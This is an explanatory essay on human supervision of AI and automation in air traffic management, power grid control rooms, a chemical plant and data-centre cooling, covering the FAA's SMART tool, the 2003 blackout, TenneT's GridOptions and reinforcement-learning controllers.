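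SMART is advisory AI. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the software's output and forward recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them to individual control facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them, and controllers remain responsible for separation throughout.

Three groups of people see each recommendation, but this may offer less protection than it seems to. If each group independently caught half of the bad recommendations, only one in eight would get past all three. But if the second and third groups relied on the first to check, half would get through. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so the FAA cannot assume that the groups check independently.

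Officials say firmly that the software will not replace controllers. Asked in April whether AI would manage the airspace, Duffy said "hell no, that's not gonna happen". In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, said that "the machine never makes a decision" and that a human traffic manager does. That is the formal arrangement, but whether managers really decide depends on how often they would notice a bad recommendation, and the FAA has not published a figure for that.

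Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as "guinea pigs for an unproven AI air traffic control system". The description is misleading if it suggests that SMART directs aircraft. His worry about testing is stronger, because the airspace around Washington is among the busiest in the country and 67 people died there in January 2025 when an airliner and a military helicopter collided. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported that talking with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of Beyer's concerns.

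A planning tool can affect safety without directing any aircraft. If it underestimates the traffic heading for a sector, the controller there has to separate more aircraft than planned. This seems a bigger risk than the software directly causing a collision, and it is easier to overlook because the error would look like ordinary heavy traffic to people in another room.

### The staffing argument

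The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing, and many controllers work mandatory overtime. Duffy has promised that SMART will reduce their stress. Members of Congress who oppose SMART argued in a letter of 9 October that giving exhausted staff new software could do harm (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

The officials' argument is only partly right. Suppose a sector can handle 15 aircraft at a time, and 18 are due at five o'clock. Delaying three of them by ten minutes removes the overload and gives the controller a calmer hour. But every aircraft still needs a controller, so the day's total work is about the same and the staffing shortage remains. Dave Riley, a retired FAA controller, also doubts that the tool will do much about the shortage, and calls it "another tool in the toolbox" in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*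 (2026).

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) listed possible staff reductions among the efficiency gains that create pressure to automate. As currently designed, SMART would not let the FAA run a sector without a controller. But if it smooths out the busiest periods, a future administration could decide that the same traffic needs fewer people, and a promise not to replace controllers with software does not cover that decision.

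The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART, and declined to predict its effect on the workforce. The union's members would be the first to notice if SMART's recommendations overloaded a sector.

### Results since the launch

At the launch, Duffy called SMART's introduction a "slow roll", according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. On 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, the FAA extended it to all 22 US centres that control high-altitude traffic. In its early results, the agency reported 180 rerouted flights, which saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four flights a day, with total savings of 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*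 reports the FAA's example of a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes, more than four times the average.

These figures count only flights that SMART helped to reroute. They leave out recommendations that managers rejected and any that made matters worse, so they cannot be used to calculate a catch rate or a wrong-override rate. Each saving is also measured against an estimate of what the flight would otherwise have done, and the FAA has not published its method for making that estimate. If the FAA had introduced the software at a few centres at a time, it could have compared delays at centres with and without it in the same week and the same weather. The national expansion ended that opportunity.

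Members of Congress had asked for evidence before the expansion. In their letter of 9 October, they complained that they had seen no reports on safety evaluation or testing, and that several sources had told them frontline safety staff learned of the launch a few days ahead or not at all. The FAA's November announcement did not address those points. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that officials maintain operational testing and staff training came before the wider rollout.

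Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports Bedford's explanation that a contractor's technician was installing a router in Arkansas when the network became unstable and flooded old copper lines with messages. His explanation does not involve SMART, but a similar failure could cut off many of a planning tool's 200 inputs at once, and traffic managers would then have to plan without it during a major disruption.

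On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and what would keep traffic control reliable if the software failed. According to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, they also cited reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The agency declined to comment and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

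Bedford gave part of the reply at a House hearing on 1 December, covered in MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. The FAA was still validating the tool with airlines, which use it to find better routes for the flight plans they submit. It had extended the tool because airlines and others wanted to try it outside the Washington region. Bedford stressed that SMART runs separately from the systems controllers use, and that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project. Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, but Bedford did not name any.

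Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He thought SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route flights around it. The FAA could test that claim by running the software on data from past storms and counting the diversions its advice would have prevented and the flights it would have moved unnecessarily.

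### Software that issues clearances

With SMART, controllers still give pilots every instruction. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany, has a more ambitious programme called ARGOS, which aims to have software issue routine clearances itself. A clearance is permission or an instruction for a flight to do something, such as climb to a new altitude. The software would handle simple traffic, and controllers would keep the flights that need judgement. It is unclear how close ARGOS is to doing this with live traffic.

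Mercer et al. (2014) describe simulations of future US air traffic control that ranged from nearly current practice to nearly full automation. In the most automated version, the ground software detected conflicts, issued instructions to resolve them, and alerted controllers to exceptional circumstances. That gives controllers the leftover tasks that Bainbridge warned about.

Designers of a mixed system also have to decide which flights go to the software. In one experiment, controllers shared a single airspace with automation, and the results suggested that this could work with a good method of dividing the flights. Most of the controllers rejected the simplest method, giving the software one sector and the controller another. They preferred to divide flights by how much they interact with other traffic. The software could take a flight that crosses no other flight's path, while two flights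 on crossing paths would stay with one controller, who could move either of them.

Dividing the traffic this way has a weakness in bad weather, when previously unrelated flights start to compete for the same gap between storms. Suppose a sector has 20 flights and the software handles 12 of them. A storm blocks the main route, eight of the 12 now conflict with other flights, and the software passes them to the controller. Within minutes the controller goes from handling eight flights to 16, and the eight new ones are those he has followed least. Automatic route setting on the railways also helped least when workload was highest. A designer could limit the problem by having the software keep its flights and ask the controller only to approve its solutions, but the controller would then have to judge advice about traffic he doesn't know well.

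Automated clearances have one advantage over automated planning because the software can check each clearance against the projected paths of all nearby flights before issuing it. A centre can also run the software alongside its controllers for months without letting it send anything. It could then compare thousands of the software's clearances with what the controllers did, and count the errors before any aircraft depended on the software. Those tests would not measure how well controllers take over after the software has handled the simple flights for a year.

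### Europe's levels for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems into three levels, each in two parts, by how much authority people keep over them.

| EASA level | What the AI does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers and analyses information | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Supports the choice of a decision | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out decisions that the person directs | Keeps full authority |
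| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Shares authority and can step in at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Steps in when the system raises an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Nothing during operation |

EASA uses "human-AI teaming" only for level 2, where software and person both act. On its scale, SMART would be level 1B. A tool that issued clearances while a controller watched each one would be 2B, and the most automated version in the simulations by Mercer and others, in which controllers waited for alerts, comes closest to 3A. The step from 2B to 3A matters most for complacency. At 2B the controller is supposed to monitor continuously, which people do badly when the software is reliable. Controllers aren't expected to do this at 3A, so safety depends on the software detecting situations it can't handle and on the controller having enough time to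 understand the traffic before acting.

The levels describe the authority a designer intends people to have, so a traffic manager who approved every SMART recommendation without reading it would still be using a level 1B system. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers levels 1 and 2, so it does not yet cover how to gain approval for software that separates aircraft without a controller supervising it. The legal duty to have a person in charge is separate from these levels and, in the EU, comes mainly from general AI law.

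## Power grid control rooms: the 2003 blackout and AI advice on congestion

Grid operators, like air traffic managers, try to keep a network from being overloaded, but they have less freedom. Air traffic managers can hold planes on the ground, whereas electricity spreads over every available path as soon as a power station produces it. Each line's share depends on the line's electrical properties and on which switches are open.

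### What a grid operator controls

Operators watch line loading, the current in a line as a share of what it can safely carry. Current heats the metal and makes it expand, so a heavily loaded line sags towards whatever is underneath. Operators also keep voltage near its target, because at low voltage a line must carry more current to deliver the same power.

Loading and voltage must stay within limits even if something breaks. Under the N-1 rule, the network must survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. When a line fails, its power moves to the others. If one line carries F₁ and a neighbour carrying F₂ fails, the first line then carries

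F₁ + d × F₂

where d is the share of the lost flow that moves to it. For two identical lines side by side, d is 1, so each can normally use only half its capacity. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis on the control rooms of the Dutch grid company TenneT, notes that operators sometimes let the calculated loading after a failure reach 100% to 120%. In the example, each line would then be running at 50% to 60% of its capacity, and losing one could overload the other.

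A grid is congested when a line exceeds its limit, or would do so after one failure. The cheapest remedy is to change the connections inside a substation so that power takes another route. Operators can also pay producers to generate less in one place and more in another (redispatch), but this takes time to arrange. As a last resort, they can cut off customers (load shedding).

Wind and solar power make congestion more frequent partly because of where people build them. Land is cheap in one part of the Netherlands where the 110-kilovolt grid is weak, so developers have asked to connect many solar parks there. A district with 40 megawatts (MW) of demand and 150 MW of solar panels has to export 110 MW at noon and import 40 MW at night over the same lines. Wind and solar output also changes with the weather, so forecasts are often wrong. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, reports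 that TenneT has had to refuse new connections in a growing number of regions and postpone maintenance, and that its redispatch costs have risen sharply.

### The afternoon FirstEnergy lost its alarms

On 14 August 2003, a series of failures that began in Ohio cut off power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada (Shepard, 2003, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*). *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the official inquiry by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reconstructs the events of that afternoon.

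FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility, relied on software that collected and displayed readings from its substations and sounded an alarm when equipment changed state or passed a limit. The last valid alarm came at 2:14 p.m. The alarm program had apparently stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up. Readings still arrived and operators could still work switches from the control room, but FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn them that the program had failed.

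At 2:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and the system moved its programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the computer support staff, who did not tell the operators. The support staff restarted the main server at 3:08, saw every expected program running, and thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still stalled. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The pens on the paper charts drew flat lines, and there is no sign that any operator reported it.

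Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing high-voltage lines, and people at other organisations were phoning to ask why. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, owned the other end of the Star–South Canton line. The Midwest ISO coordinated reliability across the region.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 2:27 | Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | AEP calls at 2:32; the operator has seen nothing |
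| 3:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line fails at 44% of its rating | Nobody notices |
| 3:19 | | AEP calls again with confirmation; the operator has had no alarm, so he sees no problem |
| 3:32 | Hanna–Juniper line fails at 88% of its rating | Operators notice falling voltages but not the lost line |
| 3:35–3:36 | | Two power plants, another FirstEnergy control centre and the Midwest ISO call about disturbances or overloads |
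| 3:41 | Star–South Canton line fails for good at 93% of its emergency rating | At 3:42 an operator tells computer support, "I think we've got something seriously sick" |
| 3:45 | Smaller lines are overloading and failing | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 4:06 | Sammis–Star line fails, and the blackout spreads beyond Ohio | |

The operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that their grid was sound, so they dismissed the calls. At about 3:35, one thought the trouble must be "somebody else's problem". A tree-trimming crew phoned to say it had seen a line hit a tree, but it named the wrong line. This misled the operator, who could see power flowing on the line the crew had named.

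Dismissing a single call may have been reasonable. To use invented figures, if the alarms are out of order 1 hour in 500 and 2% of calls about a failed line are mistaken, a call about a failure that set off no alarm is 50 times as likely when the alarms are out of order as when they work. One such call raises the odds that the alarms are out of order from 1:499 to about 1:10, so the caller is probably wrong. A second independent call raises the odds to about 5:1, and a third to about 250:1. AEP's two calls were about the same event, so they gave the operators less evidence than two independent calls would. But by 3:36 several unconnected people had called. The task force found that the operators rarely told one another about these clues, so an operator who knew of only one or two calls could still think the callers were wrong.

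The operators began to grasp their situation about 37 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin failed, which left 24 minutes before the loss of Sammis–Star. By then, any remedy had to be much more drastic. The investigators calculated that cutting off 500 MW of customer demand before 3:41 would have raised the voltage at the Star substation from 91.7% to 95.6% of its target, just above the 95% they considered the minimum. To get a similar result just before 4:06, FirstEnergy would have had to cut off 1,500 MW. The investigators concluded that this larger cut would have averted the blackout.

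### How much of it was reliance on automation

The operators' response to AEP's calls fits the definition of automation bias, since they failed to act because the alarms gave no warning. Valid readings that could have shown the alarms were wrong reached the control room's system all afternoon, but an operator checked AEP's report against the actual state of the switches only after Star–South Canton had failed for good. The operators may also have been complacent. The alarms had failed before, and one employee with experience as a real-time operator told investigators that this was not unusual. But FirstEnergy had no procedure for checking that the alarms worked, so it is hard to say how much of the lapse was the operators' fault.

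Poor tools made the bias worse. FirstEnergy's control room had no wall map of the grid, which might have shown which lines were out. The utility had software that calculated what would happen if another line failed, but running it automatically had caused trouble, so staff were expected to run it by hand when they had doubts. On 14 August the operators received no alarms that would have prompted them to run it. The Midwest ISO had working alarms, but its staff had to look up which line each open switch belonged to, and they missed the alarms.

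The operators had learned on the job how to handle ordinary days, and had no simulator training for emergencies. This may explain why they did not cut off any customers even after 3:45, when they knew the grid was in trouble. They also had few switches for doing so from the control room. Working alarms would have given them more time, but they might not have used it.

The first three high-voltage lines failed because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. All three were within their emergency ratings at the time. The company cleared its routes on a five-year cycle, which was normal in the industry, and inspectors who flew over them twice a year could not reliably judge the gap between a tree and a line. *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* (Shepard, 2003) reports that FirstEnergy's first statement blamed the alarm system for the company's failure to notice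 the lost lines. NERC, the industry's reliability council, rejected such explanations in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and blamed the people and organisations responsible for the equipment and the trees.

The silent alarm failure was also the easiest fault to fix. An alarm system can send itself a test event every minute and sound a separate warning if the event doesn't arrive. This test would have detected the failure soon after 2:14, almost an hour before the first line was lost for good.

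### GridOptions: advice the day before

FirstEnergy's software only displayed readings and warned of problems. Grid companies now want software that also recommends remedies, and TenneT has put one such tool, GridOptions, into its control room. The tool is advisory and proposes ways to reroute power through substations.

A substation connects its lines to heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins the busbars together. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two and changes the path of the power. Choosing a layout is difficult because there are so many combinations. The first version of GridOptions covered nine substations. If each had ten possible layouts, they would have a billion combinations for every period of the day. The tool allows no more than three open couplers at a time, which in this example would leave about 64,000.

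GridOptions uses a fast approximation to calculate the loading on every line for each permitted combination and each period of the next day. It keeps the combinations that stay within limits for long stretches and joins them into plans for the whole day. It penalizes plans for high loading, frequent switching, and layouts that are complicated or far from the previous one. The tool finds the plan with the lowest total penalty, then repeats the search with many weightings of the penalties. It groups similar plans, keeps 20 to 30, and checks those with the more exact simulator that operators already use. None of these steps uses a model trained on data, although Viebahn and colleagues, who work on the tool, suggest using machine learning to speed it up.

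Operators see a table with one plan per row, showing for each period the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loadings above warning thresholds. Operators can open the detailed results for any hour. They prefer to leave every coupler closed when that works. GridOptions is at about level 3 on the ten-level scale of automation because it offers several plans, and the operator has to compare them rather than just approve or reject one.

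Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often lower the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%, and that on one day, switching two substations in the morning relieved several congested hours. They do not say on how many days this held. They also found that 20 to 30 new plans every day could overwhelm operators, who have to understand a plan thoroughly before using it, and that the full search took too long. The first version therefore tested a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast. Its designers updated the list perhaps once a month, after reviewing new plans with operators. The shortlist may leave out the best plan for a particular day, but operators get to know its plans well enough to judge them.

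The designers consider trust essential, because operators who are used to software that finds problems won't necessarily trust software that proposes solutions. They therefore built the tool with operators and kept its displays close to the ones operators knew. But the paper has no figures on how often operators adopt a plan, reject a good one or accept a bad one, so its claim about acceptance only describes how the team tried to earn trust.

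Koster watched eight TenneT operators for two half-shifts and talked with four of them. He says GridOptions is at an early stage and operators compare its suggestions with their own judgement. One event shows why they still have to. The load on a line rose to 110% and then 120% of its limit, which no forecast had predicted. The operator simulated two ways of rerouting the power, and neither worked. He then isolated part of the grid, which relieved the line but broke the N-1 rule, and arranged for two producers to reduce their output by a total of 50 MW. He found out only afterwards that the cause was a plant producing 70 MW after declaring it would produce nothing.

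GridOptions would probably have missed this overload, because it works from the same kind of forecast. In Skraaning and Jamieson's classification, that miss would be a systemic failure. An operator who relied on the tool's forecast of no overload might have started looking for the problem later.

The designers of GridOptions say in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* (Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster) that it gives only one-way assistance, and they want operators and software to refine plans together. Koster's mock-up lets an operator ask for a new search limited to one region and follow an adopted plan as forecasts change. In *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues built a prototype with a similar aim, in which operators edit a layout and have the software optimise it again. A review by NESO,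 Britain's electricity system operator, found that software for rerouting power was still confined to test environments or limited control-room support, and that its interfaces were underdeveloped.

### Three networks in AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET is a European research collaboration that studies AI for power grids, railways and air traffic together. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes scenarios that researchers developed with companies such as the French grid operator RTE, TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and the Portuguese air traffic service. It is a perspective article, so it compares designs rather than results with operators.

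A proposed AI assistant for power grids would recommend remedies for congestion as it happens and learn from operators' responses. The railways are considering two arrangements. In the more automated one, the AI detects delays, reschedules trains and carries out the changes, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority. In the other, the AI suggests new schedules for the dispatcher to judge, or tests the dispatcher's own ideas. For airspace, the AI would predict when to split a sector or merge two, and either recommend the change or make it. Supervisors now make these decisions without integrated software to help them.

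Having software test a person's idea deserves more attention than it usually gets. As with conflict alerts in air traffic control, the person does the work and the software checks for mistakes, so the dispatcher keeps practising how to find solutions. The TenneT operator used software this way when he simulated his two reroutings. But he had to think of both himself, and he could have missed a good third option. An assistant could wait for the operator's proposal and then show any better one it had found, although a short deadline might rule this out.

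Mussi and colleagues express such deadlines as a last time to decide, which is the time by which an action must take effect minus the time it takes to carry out. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes. If switching takes 3 minutes, the operator has 17 minutes to decide on it. If redispatch takes 30 minutes, it is already too late unless someone foresaw the overload and started earlier. An adviser that warns half an hour earlier may therefore be more useful than one that answers a few seconds faster.

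### Learning agents as advisers

Speed is one reason grid companies are interested in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. An agent repeatedly operates a simulated grid, receives a reward for keeping it running, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Once trained, it can suggest an action almost at once, whereas GridOptions was allowed about an hour for its search. Calculation time matters to TenneT because, according to LF Energy (2026), a European security calculation it takes part in was too slow for operators' decisions.

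Researchers compare such agents in a contest called Learning to Run a Power Network. The programme of a 2023 session at Delft included talks by the winning teams, and by the Belgian grid company Elia and by TenneT on the difficulties of moving from the contest to a real grid (TU Delft, *Learning to Run a Power Network*, 2023). One difficulty, according to Mussi and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning struggles with large networks. Using the agent as an adviser takes advantage of its speed without giving it control, and the operator can check a suggestion in a simulator before carrying it out.

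A good record in simulation is still little help in judging a particular suggestion. Suppose an agent keeps a simulated grid running through 95 of 100 difficult weeks and makes 20 switching actions a week. If one bad action caused each failure, about 5 actions in 2,000, or 0.25%, were disastrous. That rate leaves out every bad action that the grid happened to survive, and the 95% mostly reflects how hard the simulated weeks were. An operator needs to know whether taking this action now would relieve the line and keep the grid safe against the next failure, whether it can be reversed, and whether anyone is working at the substation.

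The simulator can answer some of these questions within the time available. If it exposes nine in ten of the bad actions, about 1 suggestion in 4,000 is still bad. The operator then has to catch the bad suggestions that look sound in the simulation, such as an action based on a plant's false declaration or one that would endanger a maintenance crew. If he catches half of them, his check reduces total errors only when he wrongly rejects fewer than about 1 in 8,000 good suggestions. The check can be worth having even if he rejects far more than that, since a wrong rejection may only mean paying for redispatch.

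Antoine Marot of RTE and others have proposed that an agent should alert the operator in advance when it has little confidence in its actions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes this as a way to keep operators from falling out of the loop. The alerts would direct operators' attention to difficult cases, but operators would also learn to take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well, as FirstEnergy's operators did when their alarms failed. A regular test signal would reveal an agent that had stopped working but not one that was confident and wrong, so the designers would have to measure how often the agent fails without an alert.

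Explanations are also of limited use when time is short. Koster found that operators dealing with congestion sometimes had attention only for the chart of line loadings. An operator who has seconds to accept an unfamiliar action will probably judge it by whether that chart improves. TenneT's fixed shortlist suggests a better arrangement, in which the agent may choose only from actions that operators have already studied and practised. The agent would miss some good solutions, but the operator would know what each suggestion does and what to check before switching.

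## Chemical plants and data centres where AI took over control

Grid companies still want an operator to approve each switching action. Engineers at a Japanese chemical plant and some data centres started the same way but later removed the approval step, so software now controls the equipment directly. Operators can stop the software but do not check each action, which makes this full automation with a human fallback.

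### Two valves on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials uses a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant to purify butadiene, an ingredient of the synthetic rubber it makes. The column heats a mixture to separate substances by their boiling points, which are close together here, so changes in the liquid level can spoil the product. The company also wants to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible, to save money on steam.

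Ordinary automatic controllers adjust a valve according to the gap between a reading and its target, and more advanced ones use a mathematical model to choose the targets. Neither worked for the column at ENEOS's chemical plant, where rain or snow could change the temperature suddenly and holding the level steady conflicted with saving steam. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, as manager Yoshiro Sakura explained in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

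In 2020 the control-system maker Yokogawa proposed trying reinforcement learning there. The software was trained on a simulator of the column, and engineers compared its choices with past records and live data. It then recommended valve settings for six months, and operators reviewed them and typed in the ones they accepted.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI operated the valves on its own for 35 consecutive days. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the products met the required standard and that people essentially only had to monitor. Sakura said nobody had to take over. Fixed rules limited what the AI could do to the valves, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed on, and operators could stop the AI.

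Thirty-five days without an operator takeover are limited evidence of reliability. If an operator needs to take over at random moments, r times a day on average, the chance of seeing no takeover in 35 days is e^(−35r). This chance falls to 5% when r is 3/35, or about one takeover every 12 days. The trial therefore made it unlikely that the AI needed help more often than that, but could not rule out that it needed help once a month.

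The plant kept using the software, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its official adoption in March 2023. By then the controller had run for almost a year, apart from a maintenance shutdown, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa claimed a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the figure covers only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level. If that was a quarter of all the steam the column used, the total saving would be 10%.

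Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that by 2025 the AI was a normal part of operations and kept the level within 5% of its target. The plant's staff hoped to narrow this to about 2% with a new model. In 2026 Sakura said the system had run for more than four years without any problem related to the model. By the same calculation as before, four years without a problem make a rate above about 0.75 problems a year, or one every 16 months, unlikely. All these results come from ENEOS and Yokogawa, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article.

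The staff say that if something goes wrong they can stop the AI and return to normal operation. For these two valves, that means adjusting them by hand, because the conventional controllers could not do it. The plant's fallback therefore depends on a skill that its operators no longer practise. They used to make one adjustment every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 a year.

Operators may also hesitate to use their right to stop the software. During the 35-day trial, several phoned a member of the production team to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. An unfamiliar move may be an improvement or the start of a failure, and an operator who cannot tell which will find it hard to decide in time whether to intervene. The staff say operators are now comfortable leaving the valves to the AI, and one put its reliability at "100%". Their trust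 may be justified, but people also tend to stop checking a system that has never failed.

### From advice to control in data centres

Cooling takes about 30% to 40% of the energy in a typical data centre, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed software that recommended more efficient cooling settings, which staff then applied. DeepMind announced that its AI had cut the cooling bill by 40%. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and others later criticised the claim because it was not peer reviewed or reproducible.

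By 2018, Google's software was controlling data centre cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explained that operators had learned useful practices from the software's earlier recommendations, such as spreading the load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get the savings without the work. The direct system acts every five minutes. If recommendations had come that often and each had taken two minutes to check and enter, they would have filled 40% of one operator's shift. Google thus gave workload as its reason for removing the human step. Gamble and Gao do not report how many bad recommendations the operators had stopped.

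The software reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, discards actions in which it has low confidence, and chooses the most efficient one that satisfies its safety limits. It checks the chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checks it again against its own. If the cooling still breaks a limit, the system automatically goes back to a neutral state. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the older rule-based automation then takes over gradually to avoid sudden changes.

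Google reported energy savings of 12% when it launched direct control and about 30% nine months later. It measured these against the cooling system's historical efficiency, so the figures may include the effects of other changes. Gamble and Gao say the limits were deliberately narrow and wider ones could save more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control.

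*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial, in which a similar algorithm cooled a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI and a conventional controller from Trane, which provided the building controls. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Under AI control, the cooling systems used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The savings were smallest when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because the equipment was then near full capacity and there were few choices about how to run it. Google, DeepMind and Trane employees ran the trial, so it was not independent, but the daily alternation makes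 its result more convincing than a comparison with past years.

Luo and colleagues also report that an early model predicted energy use well but ignored the settings it was supposed to choose. The old controller had seldom varied some of them, so the model could do this from the weather and the demand alone. The engineers found the problem, which ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal, by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as expected.

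The AI sometimes broke its limits on temperatures and flows, about as often as the old controller did, and some limits turned out to be too tight for either controller to meet. If the AI broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, the old controller took over automatically. Either company could also switch the AI off, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

In one case the AI set a chiller to 47°F when the water supply was not supposed to exceed 45°F. The chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, and the AI had learned to allow for the difference. An operator who saw the setting might have overridden it, which would have been a mistake if the pipe sensor was accurate. If the pipe sensor was the faulty one, the AI was letting the water get too warm. The operator could tell which sensor was right only by checking a third thermometer.

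Zhan and colleagues tested a different learning system for over 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre in China, where it set the fans and water valves of the units that cool two server rooms. The centre let it control four units in a room at first, then six, then all ten or eleven. The units' energy use relative to the servers' fell by 14% to 21%, and the air stayed within its temperature limit. But the units had used only about 4% to 6% as much electricity as the servers, so the saving was roughly 1% of the servers' consumption. The AI also opened the water valves slightly more, which could have added a little work for the chillers, whose energy use the figure excludes. The paper was peer reviewed, but four of its authors worked for a company that helped fund the research.

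*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites smaller savings of 3% to 5.5% at a site in the tropics, and describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still at an early stage. These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because each has a different baseline and covers a different part of the cooling.

| System | What the AI moves | What takes over when it is off | Who measured the results |
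|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | Two valves | Operators, by hand | ENEOS and Yokogawa |
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment | Rule-based automation | Google |
| Campus and mixed-use building | Chillers, pumps and cooling towers | Trane's conventional controller | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
| Chinese data centre | Fans and valves of the air units | The units' ordinary controllers | The developers and a company that funded them |

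When an operator switches off the AI in the cooling systems, the old automation takes over. The system loses some efficiency but does not depend on anyone's manual skill. At ENEOS, the operator has to take back a hard job when something has probably gone wrong.

### Yggdrasil, before its first oil

Yggdrasil, a group of oil and gas fields in the North Sea, is often presented as an example of autonomous production. Its operator, Aker BP, is building three platforms and plans to run them from an onshore control room in Stavanger. Two will normally have nobody on board. According to Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, the third, Hugin A, will have a crew for the first years, and Aker BP hopes to leave it empty for four weeks in every six later.

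Yggdrasil cannot yet provide evidence about how well people supervise AI because its fields have not started producing. *Aker BP switches on power from shore for North Sea Yggdrasil project* (Offshore, July 2026) reported that they were on track to start in 2027, and *Aker BP's Profit Climbs 50%, Major Projects on Track for 2027 Start-Up* (Offshore Engineer, late October 2026) gave the same year.

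The AI's planned role is also smaller than the word "autonomous" suggests. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies the platforms' control systems, said in the trade magazine POWER that the AI would warn of anomalies, rank the actions to take and draft shift plans. He wants operators of such systems to keep final authority. The companies' "one-button start-up" is an aim, and it might not need AI, since ordinary automation can also run a fixed sequence of steps. *Aker BP*, a page on the website of the trade event ADIPEC, describes AI-assisted start-up and shutdown sequences as already in trials, but does not specify whether the software operates the equipment or only proposes the next step. Aker BP calls a high degree of autonomous operation its "long-term ambition".

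The clearest example of a machine acting alone is a robot on another platform, Edvard Grieg. Aker Solutions' *Successful robotics pilot boosts remote capabilities in Yggdrasil development* describes its inspection rounds, on which it took pictures and measured temperature and gas while staff in Stavanger set its schedule. The robot did not control the process, though it could still do harm by missing a leak.

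Yggdrasil is certain to change where people work. Operators will be able to start, run and shut down the process from land, but when the platform is empty, a crew will have to arrive by ship or helicopter before anyone can look at a valve or turn it by hand. People can therefore take back control on a screen within seconds but on the platform only after hours, so a safe automatic shutdown is essential.

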